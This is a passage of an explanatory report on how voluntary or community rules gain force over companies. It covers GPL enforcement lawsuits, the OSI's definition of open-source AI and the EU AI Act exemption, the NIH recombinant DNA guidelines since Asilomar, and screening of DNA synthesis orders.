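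American courts took longer to decide whether such terms were conditions or promises. Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, managed a volunteer project that made software for model railways under another open-source licence, the Artistic License. A commercial rival, Matthew Katzer, copied some of the project's files into a product and left out the authors' names and copyright notices. A trial judge treated this as a broken promise and refused an injunction against Katzer. In August 2008 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and the court read those words as a condition. It also held that programmers who charge nothing still have economic interests, such as their reputation and the improvements other people send back. In 2009 the trial judge again refused an injunction, for lack of evidence of harm. Katzer settled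 the next year and agreed to pay $100,000.

Two BusyBox developers began suing device makers. In 2007 they settled with Monsoon Multimedia, which agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, notify its customers and pay an undisclosed sum. Xterasys and Verizon also settled. In December 2009 one of the developers and the Software Freedom Conservancy sued 14 more companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. One of the 14, Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 a judge awarded $90,000 in damages and ordered it to hand over its remaining stock of the televisions at issue. Because nobody argued Westinghouse's side, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would have gone.

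In the settlements, companies took on costs they had tried to avoid. Most enforcement happens in private. The National Law Review noted in 2021 that open-source disputes seldom reach court, because the groups that enforce the licences usually work out a solution first.

Christoph Hellwig's case against VMware exposed a weakness in relying on authors to enforce a licence. Hellwig, a prominent Linux developer, argued that VMware had combined his kernel code with its own secret code in a product for running many virtual computers on one machine. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown precisely which of his protected lines were in the product, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. Neither court decided whether combining the code required VMware to publish its own, which was the question developers most wanted answered. Linux has so many authors that each owns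 only a small share, so a claim can fail for lack of proof about who wrote which part before a court considers what the company did. VMware still said it would remove the Linux code from future versions.

In France, Entr'ouvert, a small software cooperative, needed 13 years to win damages from the telecoms company Orange. Entr'ouvert had published a login-management library under the GPL, and Orange used it in a system it supplied for a government website. French courts at first held that Entr'ouvert could sue only for breach of contract. The highest civil court overturned that in 2022, and in February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed copyright. The award included €500,000 for lost revenue and €150,000 for moral harm, which are large sums for an open-source case. Entr'ouvert had the advantage that it plainly owned the whole library, which Hellwig did not have.

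### The television buyer's suit

A lawsuit in California may decide whether people who buy a product can enforce the licence themselves. In March 2018 an employee of the Conservancy bought a Vizio television that ran Linux and came without source code. PPC Land, drawing largely on the Conservancy's complaint, recounts that Vizio then supplied six versions of the code, each supposedly complete, and that the Conservancy could not fully compile any of them. In January 2020 Vizio wrote that its chip supplier should soon have more. The Conservancy wrote six more times over the next five months and received no reply. In July 2021 it bought three newer models, found no source code with those either, and sued that October.

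Vizio offered the source code in an on-screen menu, but owners could reach it only after connecting the television to the internet and accepting the company's data collection. In 2022 Vizio made nearly $300 million in gross profit from advertising and data sales, compared with $15 million from hardware. With the full source code, outside programmers could in principle study or change the part that records what people watch.

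The Conservancy is suing as a customer and claims no copyright in this case. It argues that the GPL is an ordinary contract, in which a company receives the right to use Linux and in return promises source code to whoever receives its copies. *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021) compares this exchange to paying someone to clean a carpet. The customer would then be a third-party beneficiary, a person outside a contract whom the parties meant to benefit, like a child named in a parent's life insurance.

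Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that only a copyright owner could bring such a claim. Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to state court in May 2022. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so the duty to supply it must come from the contract, and she called that duty "a covenant actionable only under breach of contract". Her reasoning is hard to reconcile with the account of the GPL as a set of conditions. If other courts follow her, American programmers could lose the infringement claims that give the licence its strongest remedies, while buyers could gain a contract claim. But her order settled only which court should hear the case, so its influence may be small.

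The state court has been cautious too. In December 2023 Judge Sandy Leal refused to dismiss the suit, although Vizio could quote Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who had once written that only copyright holders and their agents may enforce the licence. Two years later Leal ruled for Vizio on a narrower point, holding that GPLv2 does not require a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software and keep the television working. Torvalds welcomed the ruling, saying that GPLv2 covers access to source code, not control of the hardware. The Conservancy responded that it had never argued the position Leal rejected, but it still maintains that buyers are owed the scripts used to install the software.

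Leal also came close to deciding the main issue in the Conservancy's favour. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* describes a provisional finding that Vizio had made a direct contract to supply the code when an employee of the Conservancy asked for it. The ruling also provisionally rejected the third-party argument, mainly for procedural reasons. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that after hearing both sides, Leal instead left both questions for a jury in February 2026, because the parties disputed what the licence was meant to achieve, and who made the request and when.

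No verdict is known as of 5 December 2026. The trial was due to start on 12 January, but an older case took priority (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). The court then set a new trial date of 10 August. In September, the Software Freedom Conservancy's case page still listed the suit as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". That may mean another postponement, though the latest update on the page was from February.

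If the Conservancy wins, a buyer could sue with a receipt and would not have to prove who wrote each line, the requirement that stopped Hellwig. Buyers are also the people most likely to notice a breach. The remedy might still be weak. Baker Botts points out that a nonprofit devoted to open-source principles would struggle to show a financial loss, although the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

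### Why enforcers ask for code before money

The Conservancy sued Vizio to get the source code and, according to Baker Botts, is not interested in recovering money. This follows the principles of community-oriented enforcement that the Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation set out in 2015. Under these principles, enforcers should treat compliance as the main goal and lawsuits as a last resort, and should never put financial gain ahead of the public's access to the code. They may ask for money to cover costs or deter repeated violations.

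This approach suits what the programmers want. People can use a complete release of code for years, for example to repair a router, which damages would not let them do. In 2003 developers found Linux in a popular Linksys router. Linksys's owner then released source code that became the starting point for OpenWrt, a free replacement system for routers. The Software Freedom Conservancy cites OpenWrt as an example of what buyers gain from compliance, since router owners can use it to add features such as ad blocking.

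Programmers also worry that a reputation for expensive lawsuits would drive companies away from Linux. Patrick McHardy, who had worked on the same network software as Welte, showed how that might happen when he pursued dozens of companies in Germany for payments. He would get a company to sign a promise to comply, backed by a penalty, and then look for another breach. His fellow developers suspended him from their team in 2016. The next year, many leading kernel developers promised a grace period taken from the third version of the GPL. A company that breaks the licence for the first time gets its permission back if it fixes the problem within 30 days of a complaint.

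A company that expects forgiveness has little reason to spend money on compliance before the first polite letter arrives, and Vizio went on selling televisions during more than three years of correspondence and waiting. Forgiveness probably works best with companies that broke the licence through carelessness. If a company has decided to stall, the enforcer needs a believable threat of court, but few nonprofits can afford a case like Vizio's, which takes years.

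Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate of compliance with the GPL. WebAIM can scan a million home pages with one program, but checking compliance with a licence means buying the device, extracting its software, requesting the source code and trying to build it. The nearest regular figures come from Black Duck, a company that audits commercial software. Gloor cites its finding that 98% of the companies it examined used open-source code in 2025. Black Duck's 2025 report also found licence conflicts in 56% of the codebases it audited. A conflict causes no breach if the company never distributes the program, so the 56% is not a rate of violation. The audited codebases are also not a random sample, because many audits take place before a merger, and Black Duck has a commercial interest in finding conflicts because it sells the remedy for them.

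### Lawful ways around the licence

The GPL's conditions mostly apply when a company distributes software. A company that runs an online service can therefore improve a GPL program and keep the improvements secret, because the program runs on the company's own servers and customers receive only the results. Stallman's foundation offers the Affero GPL (AGPL), published in its current form in 2007, to programmers who want to close this gap. A company that modifies an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the source code.

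Large companies have responded to the AGPL by avoiding it. Google's published policy forbids its staff to use AGPL code because it judges that the risk to its own software outweighs the benefits. The ban is lawful and shows that Google takes the licence seriously, but it also means that the AGPL has not made Google publish any source code.

The third version of the GPL produced a similar reaction. Some manufacturers had begun to publish their source code but lock their devices against modified software. Programmers call this "tivoization", after the TiVo video recorder. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, says that the Vizio case has revived the argument over it. GPLv3, published in 2007, requires makers of consumer products to supply the information needed to install a changed version, as Baker Botts notes. Torvalds kept Linux on version 2. The stricter terms also lost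 the Free Software Foundation one of its largest users, Apple, which stopped updating several GPL programs in its Mac system when they moved to version 3. Apple shipped a 2007 edition of the Bash command shell for years, and it put money and engineers into a compiler under a more permissive licence, which replaced the GPL one.

BusyBox was also replaced in mobile phones after its authors' lawsuits. Google's Android now uses Toybox, a substitute under a licence with almost no conditions. Rob Landley, who had been a plaintiff in the first BusyBox cases, wrote it. A few programmers can rewrite a set of small utilities in a few years, but the Linux kernel is much harder to replace. Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, told the technology site Ars Technica that it is generally impractical for manufacturers to switch to a fully proprietary system, according to PPC Land. Gingerich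 has an interest in saying so, but Android supports his claim, since it has avoided the GPL in most of its other components and still runs on Linux. The licence therefore binds companies more strongly when the software is harder to replace.

Companies that own an open-source project can also change its licence. They usually ask outside contributors to sign over broad rights, which lets them publish later versions on new terms, though the old versions stay under the old licence. MongoDB, which makes a database, changed its licence in 2018 because cloud providers were selling its software as a service. The new licence requires anyone who sells the software this way to publish the source code of nearly everything they use to run the service. The search company Elastic followed in 2021, HashiCorp in 2023 and Redis in 2024, each with restrictions meant to stop rivals from reselling its work.

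Users could not prevent these changes, but they could copy the last open version and continue without the company. Amazon did this with Elastic's search engine, and groups of companies did it with HashiCorp's and Redis's products under the Linux Foundation, a trade association. Elastic added the AGPL as a licence option in 2024, Redis did the same in 2025, and both announced that they were open source again. The rival versions had taken some of their users and contributors, and both companies evidently valued the open-source label.

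### Who decides what "open source" means

The "open source" label comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded in 1998. The OSI's Open Source Definition sets ten criteria for licences. For instance, a licence must let users redistribute the software, and it may not discriminate against any person, group or field of use. A licence that bars military use therefore fails, whatever the reason for the ban. The OSI reviews licences against these criteria and publishes a list of those it approves. It depends on donations from sponsors that include Google and Microsoft.

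The OSI tried to register "open source" as a trademark but gave up in 1999 because the phrase was too descriptive to qualify. Copyright holders can sue over a breach of the GPL, but the OSI can only object when a company uses the phrase loosely. False advertising law helps a little. In 2022 an American appeals court upheld an order against a company that had removed a restriction from a database's licence without permission and then advertised the database as "free and open source". The database's owner brought the case, and the ruling depended on what the licence allowed, so it gives the OSI no general power over the phrase.

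For two decades the OSI seldom needed such power, because most programmers and large companies accepted its definition. Meta tested that consensus in July 2023 when it released the language model Llama 2 and called it open source. Anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta, and the licence prohibited certain uses for everyone. Within days, the OSI objected that the licence discriminated against certain users and fields of use.

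Meta kept calling Llama open source and kept most of the licence's restrictions. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Later licences denied people and companies based in the European Union rights to Llama's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The OSI repeated its objection in February 2025. Developers kept downloading Llama in huge numbers, so misusing the label, if Meta did misuse it, did the company little visible harm.

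### A definition for AI, with critics on both sides

The original definition fits AI models badly. It requires source code in the form that a programmer would prefer to edit, and it is unclear what that form is for a model. A developer can start from the weights to adjust a model's behaviour, but may also need the training data to find out why the model behaves as it does or to remove something it learned.

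In October 2024, after about two years of consultation, the OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Under the definition, an open-source AI system must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Its developer must release the weights and the code used for training and running the model. The training data may stay private, but the developer must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

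Many free-software advocates found this too lenient. They argued that if the data is the real source of a model's behaviour, describing the data is no better than describing a program's source code instead of releasing it. Kühn and the lawyer Richard Fontana stood for the OSI's board in 2025 on a platform that included repealing the definition. The OSI disqualified both because they would not sign its board member agreement as written. It defended the definition by arguing that a stricter rule would exclude almost every useful model, because hospitals cannot publish patient records and developers often have no right to republish the text they trained on.

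Meta thought the definition was too strict. It said that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older ideas of openness did not capture the complexity of current models. It did not want to publish its training code or a full account of its data while authors were suing it over the books it had used. The models that the OSI judged compliant included OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Meta's Llama 2 failed, as did models from Microsoft, xAI and the French company Mistral. The definition thus described what some nonprofits already did and changed little at the companies with the most popular models.

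It is also hard to test. Two engineers could easily disagree over whether a description of data would allow a skilled person to build an equivalent model, whereas two people who measure the contrast of grey text will get the same ratio. Settling the engineers' disagreement by experiment would require training the model again, which costs millions of dollars for a large one.

European law has given the open-source label financial value. The EU's AI Act, whose duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Legislators wrote their own test for the exemption and did not cite the OSI's. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute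 the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use.

In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission said that a model does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or limits the number of users. The OSI had criticised the user limit in Llama's licence two years earlier. The Act requires less disclosure about training than the OSI does, since a developer can qualify without releasing the training code or enough detail to rebuild the model. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to drop the restrictions that the OSI objects to, but not to meet the rest of the OSI's definition.

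The incentive is weakest for the largest models. The exemption does not cover a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In 2024, Meta reported using 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the largest version of Llama 3.1, so a fully open licence would not have earned a model of that size the exemption.

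## How did safety rules written for publicly funded biologists reach companies?

Because programmers owned their code, they could sue companies that ignored the GPL. The biologists who wrote the first safety rules for genetic engineering had no legal powers and owned nothing that companies needed. Their rules first bound universities, through research grants, and later covered companies, though less completely.

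### The pause and the guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking biologists everywhere to pause two kinds of work.

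The pause covered experiments that would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics that their species did not already resist, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. It also covered linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Nobody could enforce the pause, but biologists seem to have observed it. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and a scientist who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing the results.

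In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. Lawyers at the meeting warned that an injured laboratory worker could sue. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on the meeting's recommendations.

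### One experiment under review

The current NIH Guidelines sort microbes into four risk groups. Group 1 does not cause disease in healthy adults. Group 2 causes disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Groups 3 and 4 can cause serious or fatal disease, which may be treatable for Group 3 but usually is not for Group 4. Laboratories are classed separately into four biosafety levels, from an ordinary bench at level 1 to a sealed facility at level 4. The risk group suggests a starting level, which reviewers may change if the experiment makes the microbe more or less dangerous.

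Suppose a university biologist wants to watch *Salmonella* invade human gut cells in a dish. She plans to insert a plasmid with a jellyfish gene that makes the bacteria glow green. The plasmid also carries resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, so she can use the drug to kill any bacteria that did not take up the plasmid.

*Salmonella* is in Group 2, so she starts from level 2. Her laboratory must restrict entry during the work, sterilise its waste and use a ventilated cabinet for any step that could spray droplets into the air. She also needs approval for the experiment. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists deliberately transferring drug resistance to a microbe among the experiments that need approval from both the NIH and a local committee. This category comes from the first kind of experiment that Berg's letter paused. The joint requirement applies only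 if the microbe does not acquire the resistance naturally and the transfer could make a disease harder to control. *Salmonella* acquires kanamycin resistance naturally, so the biologist needs only the local committee's approval.

That committee, called an institutional biosafety committee, has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the university. The committee checks the proposed level, the laboratory and the training of its staff. It may add conditions, such as a ban on needles, and the biologist may not begin until it approves. If a student splashes the culture into an eye, the university must tell the NIH immediately.

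### The force of a grant

The NIH can attach conditions to its grants, although it is not a regulator. Its policy, set out in *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, applies the guidelines to all such research at any organisation that receives NIH support for it, including projects funded by others. A university therefore cannot avoid the committee by using a private donation for its riskiest experiment. If it breaks the rules, it may lose grants across the whole institution.

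The NIH used this power after Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants and his position as head of a department.

A company without NIH money had no grants to lose. If the biologist left for an investor-funded start-up, she could do the same *Salmonella* experiment there, and the guidelines would not require a review. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced bills to extend the rules to industry, but none became law. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, fearing that a statute would be harder to relax than guidelines.

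The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how the rules could hold back the scientists they covered. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard group had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for the human DNA it was using. That same month Genentech, a young Californian company, announced that it had succeeded. The rules did not bind Genentech, which had private money, and its partners had built the gene chemically, which avoided the strict rule for DNA taken from human cells. Gilbert's experiment failed because of contamination, so the rules were not the only reason he lost.

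In 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. The researchers endorsed 23 principles, known as the Asilomar AI Principles. The NIH had made the biologists' recommendations a condition of its grants, but no public funder did the same with the AI principles.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected. The city appointed a review board of mostly lay people, who heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. The board unanimously concluded that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

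On 7 February 1977 the Cambridge city council voted nine to none to pass the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance incorporated the NIH Guidelines by reference and required "all recombinant DNA experiments" in the city to follow them, whoever paid for them. This closed the funding gap within the city limits. The fine was only $200 a day, but the health commissioner could also close a laboratory, which would have hurt a company far more.

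The council kept some control. It banned the most hazardous class of experiments and put a community representative on each institution's committee. The ordinance automatically adopted later amendments to the NIH guidelines, but if the NIH lowered the precautions for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before laboratories could use it.

In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that the main target was private firms, which had to help pay for the enforcement staff. Biogen had announced plans to move to Cambridge, and its officials had said they would be happy to follow the NIH Guidelines. Their willingness suggests that the guidelines required little that Biogen would not have done anyway. The inspections and fees were an additional burden, but the company still came,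 and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. A clear local rule may have attracted firms, since they knew what they had to do to get a permit and could point to the rule when neighbours were worried.

### Companies that volunteered, and other pressures

Elsewhere, a company could voluntarily register a biosafety committee with the NIH. Around 1980, Eli Lilly and Genentech sought the agency's approval to grow insulin-producing bacteria in large volumes, although no federal law required them to. Asking made sense because Congress might have revived its bills if companies had ignored the guidelines, and because a firm that would soon need the drug regulator's approval had little to gain from a public dispute over safety.

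The best early evidence on compliance is the GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), a survey by Congress's audit office. Only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee. Those that had registered followed the guidelines more closely than public institutions did. For example, 73% of their committees had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41% of public ones. But these companies had chosen to register, so they were probably more careful than average. The auditors sent their questionnaire only to registered committees, so the practices of the other half are unknown.

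Some companies had to follow the rules because their partners did. A firm that tests a gene therapy at a university hospital usually needs approval from the hospital's biosafety committee, because the hospital receives NIH money for related research. Even a firm with no federal funding must accept the hospital's conditions to run the trial there.

Worker-safety law applies to laboratories regardless of who funds them. Since 1970, American employers have had a general duty to protect staff from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. A published guideline helps an inspector or an injured worker argue that a hazard was recognised and that a careful employer would have controlled it. Insurers and corporate customers also have an interest in whether laboratories control such hazards, but there is little public evidence of how often they have insisted on the NIH rules.

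The protection is uneven in practice. Becky McClain, a molecular biologist at Pfizer, said she had fallen ill after exposure to an engineered virus in its laboratory. In 2010 a federal jury awarded her $1.37 million because Pfizer had retaliated against her for raising safety concerns. The judge had removed her claim about the exposure from the case, so the jury did not decide whether the laboratory was safe.

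### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. They invited journalists but hardly anyone to represent the public or laboratory technicians, who would face the greatest risk. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argue that the scientists reduced a broad political question to a technical one they could answer themselves. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

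The organisers argue in their defence that a meeting of three and a half days could produce usable rules only on a narrow subject. This is a persuasive reason for limiting the agenda, but a less persuasive one for limiting who was invited. The Cambridge board later showed that lay people could master the evidence in a few months and reach a conclusion most biologists could accept.

Critics also say that the NIH gave way to scientists and industry when it relaxed the rules. In January 1980 it lowered the containment required for some experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Many researchers who used K-12 no longer had to send the NIH details of their experiments and only had to notify their local committee. Wright connects these changes to the growth of the biotechnology industry and to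 fears that research would move abroad.

Defenders reply that the evidence had changed. K-12 had lived in laboratories for decades and survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that mice did not become infected when given live K-12 carrying the DNA of a mouse virus. Opponents pointed out that some forms of the cloned viral DNA did infect mice when injected directly, but a laboratory accident would not normally expose someone that way. The defenders have the better case on K-12. The NIH's advisory committee also included more non-scientists by then, and in 1982 it rejected a proposal to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, even though one of the proposal's sponsors, David Baltimore, had helped organise Asilomar.

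### How well the committees work

Institutions appoint their own biosafety committees, whose members review their colleagues' work. Each committee's two outside members are supposed to correct for this. The GAO found that genetic engineering was the most common background among outside members too, although committee chairs considered it the least valuable background for an outsider. It also found that 45% of chairs thought it important to have an ecologist among the institution's own members, but only one committee had one.

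Outside members were still useful. Among chairs of company committees, 63% said that outside members sometimes raised scientific issues nobody else would have raised, compared with 42% at public institutions. Of all chairs, 92% did not see these members as a threat to confidential information, although companies often argue that outside reviewers would endanger trade secrets.

A committee cannot review work that it doesn't know about. In 1987 a researcher at Montana State University released genetically altered bacteria without telling his committee or the federal environmental regulator. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory, and the university did not report the infection, although federal law required it to. The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit, uncovered the infection the next year by requesting the university's records. The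 government suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and Texas A&M later paid a $1 million fine.

The GAO considered the safety record of recombinant DNA research exemplary but cautioned that the committees might not deserve the credit, since many scientists thought the technique carried little risk. A committee that prevents accidents is hard to distinguish from one that reviews harmless work. Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to post their committees' minutes online, which at least lets outsiders see whether they meet and what they discuss.

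### The 2025 order and the privately funded laboratory

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread, and that could have serious consequences for society. The order set a penalty of up to five years without federal life-science grants. It also made compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions, a reference to the False Claims Act. Under that act, an institution that lies about its compliance can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who knows of the lie can sue on the government's behalf.

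The order also required officials to draw up a strategy within 180 days for research that receives no federal money, including checks on DNA orders, and to propose legislation if they lacked the authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that earlier policies had not covered such research.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which followed in July 2026, did not close the gap. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a new statute, and it leaves privately funded work to an interagency group. Institutions that take federal life-science money must report high-risk research that others pay for. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, with a warning that refusal may affect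 future grants and contracts. That warning may worry only companies that hope to sell to the government, such as some vaccine makers.

Any laboratory, public or private, that holds certain listed pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the federal government and accept inspections. Federal control of private laboratories is weakest for microbes that are not on the list, including new ones that a laboratory creates.

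Universities have until January 2027 to set up the review committees the new policy requires. Work the NIH paused in 2025 stays suspended until agencies finish their guidance and review procedures (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

The NIH is replacing the 1976 system. Its draft, published in August in the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but not modified plants. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk work, including research with plasmids that carry reporter genes such as the jellyfish gene. The glowing *Salmonella* might therefore no longer need the full committee's approval. Institutions would have to post incident reports online, including reports of minor incidents that they would no longer have to send to the NIH. They could also report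 near misses confidentially to a new data centre, and the NIH promises not to use those reports against them unless someone caught an infection or the organism escaped.

The draft policy would cover somewhat more industry research. A company that accepted any NIH funding would have to follow the policy in all its biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, whereas the current rules apply only if the NIH supports its work with recombinant or synthetic DNA. The NIH would still only encourage companies without its funding to comply. Comments closed on 19 October, and the NIH had planned to publish the final version in the autumn, but there was no sign of it by 5 December.

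Cambridge prepared for such a change decades ago. The 1993 version of its ordinance, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, keeps the last NIH guidelines in force in the city if the NIH abolishes them. The ordinance also accepts "substitutions", so city officials may have to decide whether the new policy replaces the old rules for local companies.

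## Why do companies that make DNA to order check what they are asked to make?

The biologist who wanted glowing *Salmonella* could order the jellyfish gene instead of extracting it from a jellyfish. She would type its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, into the website of a DNA synthesis company, which would build the molecule chemically and post it to her. The NIH Guidelines cover her experiment only if NIH money supports such work at her institution, but the company receives her order whoever pays for the research. The sale is therefore a good point to catch a dangerous request, such as one for the genes of a deadly virus.

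Most large suppliers have checked their orders for years, although no general law required it. They wrote the first rules themselves. Governments, academics and nonprofits later tried to make the rules stricter and extend them to every supplier.

### What a supplier checks

A supplier's staff confirm that the customer and their institution exist, compare the names with government lists of sanctioned buyers, and look for oddities, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genes that come from dangerous microbes or encode toxins. If it finds a close match, a biologist reviews the order and may approve it, ask the customer for more information, or refuse it.

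Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a legally restricted virus. The software flags the order, and the reviewer asks what the gene is for and whether the laboratory has the necessary permits. If the answers are satisfactory, the company ships the DNA. Many flagged orders are false alarms, because harmless and dangerous microbes share many genes. Someone with training in biology still has to review each one, which is the expensive part of screening.

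### The rules that suppliers wrote

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that a few suppliers were already worried about misuse. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron agreed to try out software that compared orders with the sequences of restricted microbes.

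Suppliers also had a legal reason for concern. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers feared that an ordinary order could implicate them in a felony. In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be harmless, and had it delivered to a house in London.

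That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to align their checks and to lobby for sensible regulation before a disaster led to worse rules. The group worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Two rival rules for screening orders appeared in 2009. A group of German suppliers had drafted a code under which human experts examined the closest match to an order. In July GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a faster and cheaper method in which software would compare each order with a prepared list, without expert review. The journal *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics objected that the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew it by September. No law had changed in those two months, so the companies were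 probably protecting their reputations.

In November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol required expert review after all. *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the founding announcement on the website of ATUM (formerly DNA2.0), lists five duties for members: screen sequences, screen customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and comply with the law. The trade magazine GEN reported that the five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes, which helps explain how so few companies could set a norm for the market.

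The IGSC revised the protocol in 2017 to require yearly updates to its shared database of regulated pathogens and to limit sales of their DNA to genuine research institutions. A third version followed in 2024 to match new government rules. Suppliers outside the consortium have no duty to follow the protocol. Elegen is typical of suppliers that do follow it. In *Biosecurity Screening*, a note to its customers, it promises both automated and manual review, and a check that every customer is a legitimate researcher.

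An 80% share achieves less in DNA screening than it would in web accessibility. A blind customer can use most of the web if four in five websites are accessible, but a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier. Getting the last few companies to check orders therefore matters as much as getting the first few to do so.

### Government guidance and an international standard

In 2006 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended mandatory common standards for screening and said that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published it in October 2010. It was the world's first national guidance of its kind, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

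The 2010 guidance asked suppliers to verify customers and compare orders with the microbes and toxins that American law already restricted. Some people in the industry complained that it set a lower standard than their companies had already adopted. The guidance can hardly have constrained those companies, but it gave newer ones a benchmark. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a nonprofit research centre, found that voluntary compliance was widespread and repeated the advice to make screening a condition of federal research money.

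HHS expanded the guidance in 2023 to cover RNA, more types of DNA, and any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it comes from an unregulated organism. HHS also asked more people to share the work of screening, including customers, resellers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

The broader definition was harder to apply. A supplier can look up whether a virus is on a legal list, but biologists may disagree about whether a gene contributes to disease. Many commenters on the draft wanted the government to supply a central database. Some warned that publishing one would be dangerous.

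In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, a quality control standard for synthetic double-stranded DNA. It includes sequence screening and requires suppliers to identify their customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the US delegation. Because the quality standard includes screening, a drug company that demands ISO compliance for commercial reasons also gets a supplier that screens.

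### The price of being careful

Suppose a supplier pays $2 per order for screening software. One order in 20 sets off an alarm, and an expert earning $80 an hour spends two hours on it. That review costs $160, or $8 when spread over 20 orders, so screening costs $10 per order on average. A rival that skips it saves the whole amount. If making the DNA costs *c* and screening costs *s*, and both companies sell at cost, the rival can undercut the careful supplier by

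*s* / (*c* + *s*)

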